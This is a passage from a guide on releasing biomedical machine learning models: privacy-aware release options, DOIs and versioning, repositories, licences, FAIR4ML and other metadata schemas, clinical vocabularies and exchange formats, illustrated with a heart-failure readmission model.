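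Open weights are the most useful to other researchers. The fourth hospital could run the readmission model on its own computers, without sending patients' data anywhere, and examine every tree. But the team can never take the file back. If someone develops a better attack in 2028, it will work on every copy downloaded in 2026. Open release therefore suits models built on public data, and models that have passed a serious privacy test and whose data providers agree to it.

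With a gated download, users apply and accept conditions before they receive the weights. The conditions can forbid attempts to identify patients, and the team knows whom to contact if it finds a fault. But an approved user can run the same attacks as anyone with open weights, so the protection depends on whom the team approves and whether they keep to the agreement. Many gates on model-sharing sites are just a form and a button, which would not count as controlled access under NIH's draft.

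A query service keeps the weights on the provider's computers and returns only predictions. It suits hospitals without the staff to install a model, and the provider can log requests, limit their number and block abusers. A limit on requests would have hindered Mao and colleagues, whose main experiments aimed for 2.7 million continuations. But users can't inspect the model that produced the answer, as with AlphaFold3's web server, and they have to send their own patients' data to the provider.

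Genetics has a precedent for handling those uploads. The TOPMed imputation server, which fills in missing parts of a user's genetic data by comparing them with controlled-access genomes, encrypts its results and deletes the data after seven days. NIH does not currently let researchers build such servers themselves. In the draft policy, it asks whether it should allow this if the servers are secure, protected against known attacks, and funded or operated by a federal agency.

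In a secure environment, also called a trusted research environment, approved researchers work with the model on the provider's system, and staff check anything the researchers want to take out. This gives outsiders more freedom than a query service because they can examine the weights and run new tests, but it is a poor way to deliver a model to a hospital ward. Preen and Smith add that researchers often cannot export models they have trained in such environments, which prevents others from reproducing their results. They also say that British environments lack the tools and expertise to judge whether a model is safe to release.

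The most closed option is to publish a record of the model without the model itself. This avoids leaks through the weights and may be the only lawful choice. It also requires the best documentation, because readers can't run the model to find out what the documentation omits.

Every form needs a public record with the model's identifier, version, purpose, training data, test results and access conditions. The table lists what else each form requires.

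| Form of release | Further documentation |
|---|---|
| Open weights | Instructions for running the model, and the method and result of the privacy test |
| Gated download | Who may apply, who decides and by what criteria, how long it takes, and what users must agree to |
| Query service | Input and output formats, the version now running, what happens to uploaded data, limits on use, and how long the service will last |
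| Secure environment | How to apply, what software is available inside, and what users may take out |
| Public record only | Why the weights are unavailable, when the team deleted them if it did, and the code, settings and data versions needed to retrain |

The record can also disclose information about patients. If the readmission team reported results separately for patients over 100, and the test set contained only two, both readmitted, readers would learn each patient's outcome. Statistical agencies avoid this by setting a minimum number of people for every cell in a published table, and the same rule works for a model's test results. Any example input that comes with the model should describe an invented patient.

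### The readmission model and a genome generator

What a team should share depends heavily on the data and the type of model. For contrast, suppose another team trains a generative model on genomes from dbGaP to produce artificial genomes for testing software.

| Question | Readmission model | Genome generator |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides about release? | The hospitals, through their agreements with the team | NIH, through the data use agreement and the 2025 notice |
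| What might an attacker learn? | Whether a known person was in the training data | Possibly stretches of a participant's genome |
| Who may receive the weights? | Anyone the hospitals' agreements allow | Collaborators who are also Approved Users |
| What happens when the project ends? | The team can keep the weights available | The team deletes the weights, unless NIH renews the project |
| What can always be public? | The record and, if the hospitals agree, the code | The record and the code, provided they contain no controlled data |

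The readmission team should set a minimum number of patients per branch, limit the depth of the trees, and then run a membership attack on the finished model, grouping all of each patient's admissions together. If the attack does little better than chance, even for the patients it classifies with the most confidence, open weights are defensible. If the hospitals remain uneasy, a gated download is the next best option, because the fourth hospital could still test the model on its own patients without sending their data away. The team's hasty first release skipped all of these steps, and removing the file from the repository won't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

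The genome team has fewer decisions to make about the weights, but its record needs more work. The team should publish its training code and settings, and name the exact dbGaP studies and versions it used so that another Approved User can request the same data. Before the project closes, it also needs to finish every test it wants to report.

The notice forbids sharing "the model" but doesn't specify whether that includes a public query service, which would let outsiders query the model without receiving its parameters. Because Mao and colleagues recovered training sequences from outputs alone, the team should get NIH's written approval before offering such a service or publishing a large collection of the artificial genomes.

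## Choosing an identifier, a repository and a licence

Once the readmission team and the hospitals have agreed on who may have the weights, the team needs to give the model an identifier, deposit it in a repository and attach a licence. Five FAIR principles apply here: F1 and F3 cover the identifier, F4 the searchable record, A1 retrieval and R1.1 the licence. The choice of repository settles much of this, because repositories usually issue the identifier, pass the record to search services and decide whether a depositor may leave the licence field blank.

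### What a DOI adds to a web address

A web address gives a file's location, so it can stop working when the file moves. BioModels, a repository for mathematical models of biological systems, was based at the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in Britain for nearly two decades before it began moving to the United States in 2025 (EMBL-EBI, *BioModels data resource moves to the University of Florida*). Sheriff (2026), in *BioModels Update*, told users that the old web address would redirect to a new one from 1 March, and that programs written for the old address might stop working. This move was careful and came with months of notice, but old links often simply break when a laboratory reorganises its website.

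A DOI link takes the reader's browser to a central resolver, which redirects it to the record's current location, as the training guide PID4NFDI's *DOI* explains. If the files move, the repository must update the registered address so that every paper citing the DOI still leads to the record. According to *DOI Persistence*, from DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs for research outputs, nobody can delete a DOI, but a repository can still lose the files. A DOI also normally opens a page about the model rather than the weights themselves, so a program that downloads the weights from a fixed address can still fail after a move.

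### When a new version needs a new DOI

According to OpenAIRE, the general-purpose archive Zenodo registers two DOIs when someone first publishes an upload. One identifies that version, and the other, the concept DOI, covers all versions and opens the latest. A model with versions 1.0 and 1.1 therefore has three DOIs. The University of Münster's *DOI versioning* recommends normally citing the version DOI, so that readers get the exact files. If the fourth hospital tested version 1.0 of the readmission model but cited the concept DOI, its readers might later download a version the hospital never tested. CERN's *DOI versioning* adds that version DOIs have no ending such as ".v1", so the record has to give the version number.

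A model usually needs a new version, with its own DOI, when its files change but not when only its description is edited. A retrained model therefore gets a new DOI, as do the same weights saved in another file format. Adding the paper's DOI to the record does not require one. The team can also correct a wrong AUROC in the record under the same DOI, but a hospital may have chosen the model because of the old figure, so the record should include a dated note of the correction.

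On Hugging Face, owners request a DOI from a settings page and need another for a new version, as Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* explains. Once a model has a DOI, its owner can no longer delete, rename or hide it. In the forum thread *Delete a repository with DOI*, someone who had created a DOI by accident needed the site's staff to remove the model. More seriously, a user in *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?* had published a dataset containing another owner's data and could not take it down. A team should confirm that it has the right to publish the material before it requests a DOI. The Imageomics Institute first requires approval from its senior data scientist or leadership, according to ABC Center's *DOI Generation*, and this is a sensible rule for patient data too.

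### Links among the model, data, code and paper

The readmission model, its dataset, its code and the paper will probably sit in four places, and each record should link to the other three. DOI metadata have a field for these links, called related identifiers. LYRASIS, a library organisation, explains that several search services collect these metadata, so a link entered once can appear in other catalogues. It also notes that Google Dataset Search indexes DOIs labelled as datasets. A record labelled as a model may not appear there, so the team should check where the model's record does appear before considering F4 met.

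Many models lack such links. Kherroubi Garcia and colleagues report that the literature contained fewer than 1,000 citations to the more than 17,000 models available through DataCite, because neither the models' metadata nor the related papers cited them. They suggest grouping a project's parts under one container, such as an RO-Crate or a Research Activity Identifier, which identifies a whole project.

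Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, measured how well such links work in practice. They examined small language models and models derived from others, for instance by fine-tuning or compression, but did not focus on biomedicine. In May 2026 they collected the records of 191,375 public Hugging Face repositories and 2,214 papers. They scored each paper on whether the public record showed which earlier model the work built on, what the researchers had released, and how the paper was connected to the release.

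| Evidence in the public record | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one useful signal | 2,008 | 90.7% |
| The family of the earlier model, and released code or more | 401 | 18.1% |
| The same, with a direct link between paper and release | 400 | 18.1% |
| The same, with weights, data or another asset beyond code | 136 | 6.1% |
| The same, with several assets or a full recipe | 50 | 2.3% |

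Of the papers, 30.6% linked to a code-hosting site and 10.5% to Hugging Face, but Lu and colleagues could match a link to a particular Hugging Face model repository in only 5.6%. Other links could lead to an organisation's home page, an example or software the researchers had used. Only 46.8% of the repositories had licence tags, and 33.3% had references to scholarly work.

However, the largest drop in the table after the first row comes from 265 papers that offered code or instructions without weights or data, so missing links were not the main reason so few papers had well-coordinated evidence. A link to code also counted as a direct link, so at least 12 of the 136 best-documented papers had no matching Hugging Face repository.

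The scores reflect what a reader can see, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether any model runs. One expert from the team checked samples of the labels and confirmed those for released files in all 50 cases. But only 28% of 200 papers clearly identified a single main model that the work built on.

Lu and colleagues propose a minimal record with seven fields: the model's role, the form of the package, its relation to the paper, its relation to any earlier model, the strength of the evidence for that relation, the released files, and the licence or access terms. The relation to the paper would be especially useful for the readmission model, because if the fourth hospital publishes its own test, readers should be able to tell that paper from the one that introduced the model.

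### Where to deposit the model

A general archive preserves files of any kind, while a model hub makes models easy to find and run. Biomedical collections cover fewer models and sometimes check them. The table compares five repositories.

| | Zenodo | Hugging Face | BioModels | BioImage Model Zoo | BioAIrepo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | DOI for each version and one for all | DOI on request | Its own model ID | Its own model ID | Accession number |
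| Required metadata | Basic description, and a licence for public files | Little, and weak enforcement of the licence policy | Any format, with standard ones recommended | Description in a standard format | Still under development |
| Checks before acceptance | None of scientific quality | None of scientific quality | Curators reproduce a published figure for the curated section | Checks against the format | Curated first set |
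| Restricted access | Yes, with a public record | Yes, through gated downloads | No | No | No, intended for open sharing |
| Promise of preservation | Backed by CERN | None by default | Florida runs it, and EMBL-EBI keeps an archival copy | Depends on a research collaboration | Part of an EMBL-EBI database |

CERN, the European physics laboratory, hosts Zenodo. CERN's experimental programme extends more than 20 years ahead, according to Zenodo's *Infrastructure* page, which is a better guarantee than most research projects can offer. Zenodo accepts any licence, but depositors must choose one for public files (*About Zenodo*). Harvard Medical School listed the default in 2023 as CC0, which gives up the depositor's rights, so the team shouldn't skip the licence field. Each record is normally limited to 50 gigabytes and 100 files, though OpenAIRE says that users can request more. Tree models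 are far smaller than this limit. Zenodo's staff do not assess scientific quality (*What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*), so a Zenodo DOI is not evidence that a model works.

Hugging Face is more convenient for people who want to run a model. It cross-links a model with its paper and lets owners group related versions, which it advises them to do. But an owner can permanently delete a model that has no DOI, as the site announced in Hugging Face's *[New] You can now delete a model from the website!*. The model card would disappear with the weights, so the release would fail A2.

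BioModels does the most checking. Authors may submit any biologically relevant model, and an expert compares the code with the paper and reproduces at least one of its figures before the model enters the curated section. In *BioModels' model of the year 2024*, Malik Sheriff, Asari and colleagues (2026) justify this check by citing an earlier evaluation of 455 published models, nearly half of which could not be reproduced from the information in the manuscript. Curation takes time, and in late 2025 BioModels listed 1,096 manually curated models and 1,666 without curation. Most models in the repository describe known mechanisms, but it also has a collection of machine learning models. Ersilia's *BioModels Annotation*, a guide for drug discovery models, lists training code, dataset information and evaluation metrics among the things to share there.

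The BioImage Model Zoo holds models for analysing microscope images. AI4Life, the European project behind much of its development, emphasises the zoo's standardised metadata and connections to common analysis tools. The project's first phase ended in August 2025, according to EMBL. *Assessing the reproducibility of a bioimage analysis workflow characterising tissue flow*, published in June 2026, describes an attempt to repeat a published analysis of fruit fly tissue. The researchers concluded that they needed help from the original authors, who did not reply to their emails. They write that depositing the trained model in the zoo or on Hugging Face would have made the original work substantially more reproducible.

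EMBL-EBI's *BioAIrepo* is a pilot with a wider scope, covering microscopy, gene splicing, protein structure and other subjects. It stores weights and metadata and links to the training and test datasets. In September 2025 it held only a small set of models, according to *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*, and its developers were still working on a simpler way to submit models.

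Some platforms run models for their users. PredictMod, at George Washington University, hosts clinical prediction models, and HIVE Lab's *PredictMod Model Submission* asks developers to list every software package the model needs, with versions. SciLifeLab in Sweden issues DOIs for public web applications built around a model. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative decides which models to accept, and its *Submit your model to the platform* limits submissions mainly to fields such as single-cell biology and imaging, so the readmission model would probably not qualify.

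Zenodo is the best place for the readmission model's permanent copy, because the team can restrict the files and still publish the record. The team could add a Hugging Face page for convenience, but it should link to the Zenodo DOI, because a second DOI for the same weights would split the citations and leave readers unsure whether the files differ.

### Licences for weights, code and data

Permissive software licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, let anyone use, change and sell a work if they pass on the licence text and copyright notices. They suit the readmission team's scripts. The admissions data need a data use agreement that each approved user signs. Choosing a licence for the weights is harder, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. Kherroubi Garcia and colleagues recommend identifying any licence by its code in SPDX, a standard list, so that software can recognise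 it.

Applying one licence to everything can cause conflicts. A team that puts an MIT licence on a folder containing both scripts and weights tells companies that they may sell the model, but the hospitals that supplied the data may have allowed only non-commercial research. Datasets' licences can also conflict. One may forbid commercial use, while another permits it and requires anything adapted from the dataset to carry the same licence. If a model trained on both datasets counts as an adaptation, no licence can satisfy both sets of terms.

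Courts have not settled whether it does. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, cite two American cases about training on copyrighted text. The court rejected a fair use defence in one and largely accepted it in the other. With patient data, the contract usually matters more than copyright, because the team has to keep its promises to the hospitals whatever the law on weights turns out to be. Somebody who downloads the weights has no agreement with the hospitals, and the team cannot grant rights it never received, so it must write any restriction it has accepted into the model's own licence.

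Users can check for inherited restrictions only if they know what a model was trained on. Jewitt and colleagues collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets. They then traced chains from datasets to models to applications on GitHub, keeping only models and applications with some sign of public interest. That left 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications, again with no particular focus on biomedicine. Among these, 96.5% of the datasets and 93.4% of the models had no LICENSE file, compared with 39.8% of the applications.

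When all three parts of a chain had a permissive label, they checked whether the files contained what the licence requires people to pass on.

| Permissively labelled | Number | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations had both the licence text and the notice. Notices were also often lost when datasets and models were reused. The dataset's notice was preserved in 16 of 58 links from a fully documented dataset to a model, and the model's notice was preserved in 121 of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application.

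Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, argue that without these files, reuse may fall outside the licence and expose users to legal claims. An owner who labels a model "MIT" has clearly signalled permission, and a court might well accept that. But a careful hospital cannot pass on a notice that doesn't exist, and the label doesn't show who granted the permission. The readmission team can add a LICENSE file with a copyright line in a few minutes.

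### Licences that restrict how people use a model

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or producing misinformation. The Open RAIL versions let people use, modify and share a model without charge, including commercially, but anyone who passes it on must impose the same restrictions.

Supporters of use restrictions in licences argue that, with these restrictions, developers who fear misuse will release models they would otherwise keep private. A restriction in the licence also stays with the model when it is shared, whereas terms of use on a website may not. Jewitt and colleagues cite legal scholars who consider many such terms more fragile than licence conditions.

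Critics object that the restrictions are often vague and hard to enforce. The restrictions also conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which does not allow limits on the field of use, so a project that accepts only open-source components has to reject the model. The Open RAIL licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids using the model to provide medical advice or interpret medical results. A team that copied these standard restrictions for the readmission model might forbid the model's main purpose.

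Neither 2026 audit tested whether these licences increase or reduce reuse, and Jewitt and colleagues examined only permissive ones. R1.1 requires a clear licence but does not specify how much reuse it should allow. Clarity is still a reasonable test of a restriction. A hospital's lawyers can apply "do not use this model to set insurance premiums", but they would have to guess what "do not cause harm" forbids. Warnings about patients for whom the model works poorly belong in the model card.

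### The readmission model's records

Suppose that after publishing version 1.0, the team finds that a script failed to convert some of the second hospital's blood pressures from kilopascals. The team corrects the script, rebuilds the dataset and retrains the model as version 1.1. In the table, short invented names stand for the DOIs.

| Record | DOI | Links in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all versions | MODEL | Opens the latest version, now 1.1 |
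| Model 1.0 | MODEL-1.0 | Trained on DATA-1.0, made with CODE-1.0, introduced in PAPER, replaced by MODEL-1.1 |
| Model 1.1 | MODEL-1.1 | Trained on DATA-1.1, made with CODE-1.1, new version of the model in PAPER, replaces MODEL-1.0 |
| Dataset 1.0 | DATA-1.0 | Prepared with CODE-1.0, used to train MODEL-1.0, described in PAPER, replaced by DATA-1.1 |
| Dataset 1.1 | DATA-1.1 | Prepared with CODE-1.1, used to train MODEL-1.1, corrects the data in PAPER, replaces DATA-1.0 |
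| Code 1.0 | CODE-1.0 | Produced DATA-1.0 and MODEL-1.0, described in PAPER, replaced by CODE-1.1 |
| Code 1.1 | CODE-1.1 | Produced DATA-1.1 and MODEL-1.1, corrects the code in PAPER, replaces CODE-1.0 |
| Paper | PAPER | Cites MODEL-1.0, DATA-1.0 and CODE-1.0 |

The team cannot enter all these links at first, because some of the DOIs don't exist yet. Zenodo can reserve a DOI before publication, so the paper can cite the model and the model's README can include the model's DOI. The team can add the remaining links later by editing the records. The Helmholtz Metadata Collaboration's *FAQ for the use of DataCite DOIs* confirms that a DOI stays the same when its metadata change.

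The AUROC figures of 0.78 and 0.71 are for version 1.0. The team has to repeat the tests with version 1.1, including at the third hospital, before adding any figures to that version's record. The team can license the code under Apache-2.0, share the weights under the terms that the hospitals approved, and keep the data under their access agreement.

The team should compare the hash of the unnumbered file from the hasty first release with that of version 1.0. If they match, a note in the old repository can point to MODEL-1.0. If they don't, the note should identify the file as an earlier, unsupported model, and the team should publish the file's hash so that anyone with a copy can check which model they have.

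## Writing metadata that software can read

The readmission team's Zenodo record gives version 1.0 a DOI, a licence and links to its data, code and paper. But a program can't extract from it which patients the model is for or how the model performed at a hospital it wasn't trained on. Teams usually write this information as prose in the model card.

Suppose the card includes the sentence "At a third centre (6,000 admissions), discrimination fell to 0.71." An analyst at the fourth hospital who searches a catalogue for "heart failure models tested at an outside hospital" needs that sentence, but a search for those words misses it because it contains neither "tested" nor "outside hospital". The same search may return a card with the sentence "We have not tested this model at an outside hospital". A paragraph of prose meets neither principle I1, which requires a formal, shared language, nor I2,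 which requires shared vocabularies.

A current language model could probably interpret both sentences, but using one to read every card for every search would be slow and expensive, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models. It makes more sense to convert the card into structured fields once, perhaps with a language model's help, and have the team check the result.

### Schemas, vocabularies and JSON-LD

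A schema is an agreed list of fields, with their meanings and permitted values. One field might record the task a model performs. A shared vocabulary standardises the terms people enter there, so that one team doesn't write "classification" and another "label prediction" for the same task.

JSON is a plain-text format that stores information as pairs of names and values, such as "version" and "1.0". A program can read the pair but cannot determine whether "version" refers to the model, the data or the file. JSON-LD (JSON for linked data) solves this by linking each name to a web address that identifies its definition. A value can also be the identifier of another record, so a program can follow links from a model to its training data and then to the hospitals that supplied them. JSON-LD is one way of writing RDF, the structured web format that satisfies I1.

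### FAIR4ML

FAIR4ML, the Research Data Alliance group's schema for models, comes mainly from researchers at ZB MED, a German information centre for the life sciences, and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. They built it on schema.org, a general vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines.

The June 2024 draft of *FAIR4ML Metadata Schema* (Castro, Garijo and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as a kind of "creative work", a schema.org category that also covers articles and datasets. It takes 29 fields from schema.org and five from CodeMeta, a vocabulary for software, and adds 13 of its own. The table shows the most useful fields.

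| Subject | Fields | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and rights | identifier, name, version, author, license, conditionsOfAccess | schema.org |
| Purpose | mlTask, modelCategory, intendedUse | FAIR4ML |
| Data | trainedOn, validatedOn, testedOn, evaluatedOn | FAIR4ML |
| Earlier model | fineTunedFrom | FAIR4ML |
| Running the model | softwareRequirements, memoryRequirements | schema.org |
| Instructions | usageInstructions | FAIR4ML |
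| Risks and ethics | modelRisks, ethicalLegalSocial | FAIR4ML |
| Support | readme, issueTracker, referencePublication | CodeMeta |

Medical researchers could easily misuse the four data fields because medicine and machine learning use "validation" differently. In machine learning, a validation set is usually data that developers use to choose settings during development, and it belongs under validatedOn. In medicine, "external validation" means testing a finished model on patients from somewhere else. The third hospital's admissions therefore belong under evaluatedOn, which covers data from outside the original split.

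Even a correct entry under evaluatedOn doesn't prove that the test took place at another hospital, because the field also covers benchmarks. To check, the search program has to open the records of the training and evaluation data and compare the hospitals. The analyst can get an answer only if both datasets have good records too.

Some fields, such as modelRisks, accept only free text, so a program can find the passage about risks but can't reliably interpret it. The draft also has fields for the datasets used in testing but none for the resulting scores, which is a serious gap for a clinical model. According to a later survey, FAIR4ML has terms for evaluation metrics, so a team should check the newest version before defining its own terms.

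That version appears to be 0.1.0, which Castro, Garijo and colleagues published in October 2024 (*FAIR4ML-schema*). Few platforms use it. The main example is MLentory, a registry that collects descriptions of models from sources including Hugging Face and OpenML and converts them to FAIR4ML (Quinones Virgen, 2025). Users can search the converted records on a website, and programs can query them directly (NFDI4DS, *MLentory*). ZB MED runs the registry and still labels it beta. In July 2026, ZB MED announced a talk on the schema with two use cases from "early adopters" (*Research Data Alliance & FAIR4ML, a vocabulary to describe AI models*, 2026).

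FAIR4ML leaves dataset descriptions to Croissant. The data fields in FAIR4ML accept a link to a Croissant record, so the readmission model's record only has to identify the dataset. The column definitions, the patient split and the files stay in the Croissant record, where the team can correct them once for every model that uses the data.

The boundary may move. Croissant remains focused on data but covers much more than it did when work on FAIR4ML began, according to notes from an October 2025 meeting, Research Data Alliance's *RDA 25th Plenary Meeting [part of IDW 2025] Collaborative Notes* (2025). Participants found it hard to bring Croissant, CodeMeta and schema.org together. They also wanted to spare researchers the extra work in the short term, though one suggestion was for journals to require the metadata.

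### Other ways to describe a model

Hugging Face's model cards begin with a header of named fields, which owners can fill in through a form, by editing the file or with a program. *Ensuring FAIRness in Machine Learning Projects* (Efeoğlu, Chen and Schimmler, 2024) compares eight of these fields with schema.org. It finds counterparts for the licence, language, software library and tags, but none for the datasets, metrics, type of task or evaluation results. The four without counterparts are the ones specific to machine learning, which is a good argument for an extension such as FAIR4ML.

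The header is by far the most widely used of these formats and the easiest for a small team. However, Hugging Face doesn't require owners to fill it in consistently. A dataset's name in the header may also be ambiguous, unlike a DOI.

The Model Card Report Ontology is the only format here designed for biomedicine. An ontology defines concepts and the relationships between them in formal logic, so that software can draw conclusions from them. *Toward a standard formal semantic representation of the model card report* (Amith, Cui and colleagues, 2022) introduces 38 core concepts and connects them to existing biomedical and software ontologies, for a total of 954 concepts. Its model card has four main parts: model details, model parameters, quantitative analysis and considerations.

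To test the ontology, a researcher used it to encode two cards by hand, one for a model of complications after a coronary stent and one for a model that predicts HIV status from social networks. Software then checked the ontology for logical contradictions and found none. It also inferred simple facts, for instance that a statement in one section of a card belongs to the card as a whole.

This shows that the structure can hold a biomedical model card, but two cards are a small test. In the examples, many sections are still blocks of text attached to a concept. A program could find the section on trade-offs but not tell what the trade-offs are. The imported vocabulary also lacked terms for specific types of neural network, so the team had to use the general term.

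*MRM3* (Čop, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) focuses on choosing a model automatically. Its schema covers training settings, performance, hardware, energy use and response time. The researchers recorded 22 models that locate wireless devices and put them in a graph database, which stores records as a network of linked items. A query for the models that used the least energy took about 3 milliseconds.

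Such a query would be impossible with prose cards, but the example ranks models trained on different datasets and doesn't display their accuracy, so the first model on the list could be the wrong choice. Čop and colleagues also left out licences and citations because they considered them unnecessary for automatic selection. The readmission team would have to add a licence field to satisfy R1.1.

AI4EOSC, a European cloud platform, requires a metadata file for every model in its catalogue, and software checks the file against a schema whenever developers update the model. Developers enter a title, summary, description, DOI, tags and links to data or weights, though some fields are optional. The platform copies the licence and modification dates from GitHub.

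*AI4EOSC* describes how the platform then converts the file to the RDF formats JSON-LD and Turtle, and to MLDCAT-AP, a European standard for listing models in data catalogues. The platform can also convert its provenance records to FAIR4ML. Researchers therefore write the information once and don't need to learn four formats.

MLDCAT-AP keeps changing. Efeoğlu and colleagues criticised it in 2024 for having no way to describe hardware requirements. According to Interoperable Europe's *MLDCAT-AP*, a version released in February 2025 added hardware and environmental impact, partly to match the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. SEMIC published another candidate version in May 2026 (*MLDCAT-AP*, 2026).

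The next table compares how the five formats handle facts that the fourth hospital needs.

| Format | Training data | Test scores | Licence | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR4ML (June 2024 draft) | Link to a dataset record | No field | Yes | Left to the platform |
| Hugging Face header | Dataset names | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Model Card Report Ontology | Dataset section | Quantitative section | Yes | Logical consistency |
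| MRM3 | Linked dataset entry | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI4EOSC file | Optional link | In a separate provenance record | Copied from GitHub | Yes |

### What the 2025 survey found

These formats are a small sample. *A Survey on Metadata for Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, by Gesese, Chen and colleagues, examined seven platforms and eleven standards in 2025. It scored each standard on relevance to machine learning, adoption, formal meaning, support for FAIR and maturity, and none received full marks on all five.

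General standards such as schema.org and DataCite scored well on adoption and maturity but have few or no fields for models. FAIR4ML got full marks on the relevance, formal meaning and FAIR criteria, but zero on adoption and maturity. Two of the survey's authors also helped write FAIR4ML, so its low scores are more credible than its high ones.

The platforms differ just as much. OpenML, a site for sharing datasets and experiments, has well-structured metadata that programs can query. GitHub has no schema for models, and most of the information about them is in README files. Zenodo's records are reliable for citation but have no fields for a model's architecture or training metrics. The readmission team should therefore upload its JSON-LD file to Zenodo with the weights.

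Gesese and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch that make it hard to combine records:

- Two schemas may use different names for one thing, such as "author" in schema.org and "creator" in DataCite.
- Two records may use one word for different things. "Accuracy" could refer to the test set or the validation set.
- One record may name a family of models and another an exact version.

A crosswalk, a table that matches the fields of two schemas, can fix the first problem, but experts usually have to write it by hand. It can't fix the other two if the original record lacks the necessary detail. The survey also found that most standards describe a model at a single point in time and handle retraining poorly.

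### Codes for diagnoses, tests and outcomes

FAIR4ML defines the fields in a model's record but doesn't provide medical terms to put in them. Three vocabularies cover most of what the readmission team needs. SNOMED CT has codes for clinical concepts, including diseases and procedures. LOINC identifies laboratory tests and other measurements. ICD, the International Classification of Diseases, groups diagnoses for statistics and, in many countries, billing.

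| Item | Vocabulary | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | SNOMED CT | 84114007 |
| Heart failure | ICD-10 | I50 |
| Systolic blood pressure | LOINC | 8480-6 |
| Creatinine in blood, by mass | LOINC | 2160-0 |
| Creatinine in blood, by number of molecules | LOINC | 14682-9 |

Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has a separate code for each kind of unit. This helps prevent mix-ups, because the same result can be recorded as 1.0 milligram per decilitre or about 88 micromoles per litre. But the blood pressure code doesn't distinguish millimetres of mercury from kilopascals, so the team still has to state the unit, preferably with a standard unit code.

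The metadata record should list every diagnosis code a team used to select patients. In ICD-10, heart failure caused by high blood pressure has a separate code, I11.0, so a team that selects patients only by a main diagnosis of I50, the general heart failure code, may miss these patients. The record should also name the ICD edition, because ICD-9 used 428 for heart failure. SNOMED CT may create an access problem under FAIR principle I2, since users outside its member countries generally need a paid licence.

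No single code can define "readmission". The readmission model predicts an unplanned admission to either of two hospitals, for any cause, within 30 days of discharge. Another team might include planned returns, count only returns for heart failure, or track patients at every hospital in the region. Both teams could call their outcome "30-day readmission" and publish AUROCs that aren't comparable.

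The same problem could affect the readmission team's results. If the third hospital counted planned returns, part of the drop from 0.78 to 0.71 could come from a different label rather than different patients. The team should write the definition as a rule that includes the time limit, the hospitals, the treatment of deaths and transfers, and the codes that mark an admission as planned. It can then give the rule its own identifier and link to it from the model and every test dataset.

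### Making the model itself interoperable

A hospital can't use a model it can't open, even if the metadata record is perfect. Many Python programmers save models with a tool called pickle, and loading the file often requires the same library versions that were used to save it. Opening a pickle file can also run hidden code, so a hospital should never open one from an unknown source.

Exchange formats reduce this dependence on particular software. The two best known are PMML and ONNX. PMML, the older one, describes models such as regressions and decision trees in structured text, and can include rules for missing values. ONNX represents a model as a network of standard calculations. It began as a format for neural networks but also supports tree models, so either format could suit the readmission model.

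An ONNX file specifies the type and shape of a model's inputs and outputs. For a model that predicts hospital readmission, the input might be a table with one row per admission and 40 numbers in each row. Software can use this information to reject a row with 39 numbers, but not to detect that 40 numbers are in the wrong order. If someone swaps age and blood pressure, the model will still return a risk. The metadata should therefore list each input's position, name, code and unit, and state whether the output is the probability of readmission or of staying out of hospital.

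Converting a model can change its results, as Duarte and colleagues warn in their work on physics models. Rounding a neural network's weights usually shifts its output slightly, but a tree model can change more abruptly. If a tree splits patients at a creatinine of 1.2500001 and the converter rounds this to 1.25, a patient with a value of 1.2500001 may end up in the other branch. Converters may also handle missing values differently from the original program.

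The team can check for this by running all 9,600 test admissions through both versions. It should report the largest difference in predicted risk and how many patients cross the threshold for extra follow-up. Comparing the two AUROCs isn't enough, because if conversion added five percentage points to everyone's risk, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same.

Duarte and colleagues found no widely accepted standard format for exchanging AI models, and recommended describing the hardware and any adjustments made for it. Another option is a container, which packages the model with the operating software and libraries it needs so that it runs in nearly the same environment elsewhere. AI4EOSC builds a new container when a model's code changes and publishes it for use on other systems. For the readmission model, a container could also include the scripts that prepare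 a patient's record, which an exchange file may leave out. The container would still need updates when someone finds a security flaw in one of its libraries.

### A record for the readmission model

The following JSON-LD record uses field names from the June 2024 draft of FAIR4ML. Short invented names again stand in for DOIs, and DATA-H3 is the record for the third hospital's admissions.

```json
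{
  "@context": "context.jsonld",
  "@id": "MODEL-1.0",
  "@type": "fair4ml:MLModel",
  "name": "Heart failure readmission model",
  "version": "1.0",
  "license": {"@id": "WEIGHTS-LICENCE"},
  "keywords": {
    "@type": "DefinedTerm",
    "name": "Heart failure",
    "termCode": "84114007",
    "inDefinedTermSet": "SNOMED CT"
  },
  "fair4ml:mlTask": "binary classification",
  "team:outcome": {"@id": "OUTCOME-1"},
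  "softwareRequirements": "XGBoost 2.1",
  "fair4ml:trainedOn": {"@id": "DATA-1.0#train"},
  "fair4ml:testedOn": {"@id": "DATA-1.0#test"},
  "fair4ml:evaluatedOn": {"@id": "DATA-H3"},
  "team:result": {
    "@type": "PropertyValue",
    "name": "AUROC",
    "value": 0.71,
    "team:measuredOn": {"@id": "DATA-H3"}
  }
}
```

| Lines | Meaning |
|---|---|
| @context | Points to a file that links every field name to its definition. Names without a prefix come from schema.org |
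| @id | Identifies the model that the record describes |
| @type | Tells software that the object is a machine learning model |
| name, version | Give the title and the exact release |
| license | Links to the terms for the weights |
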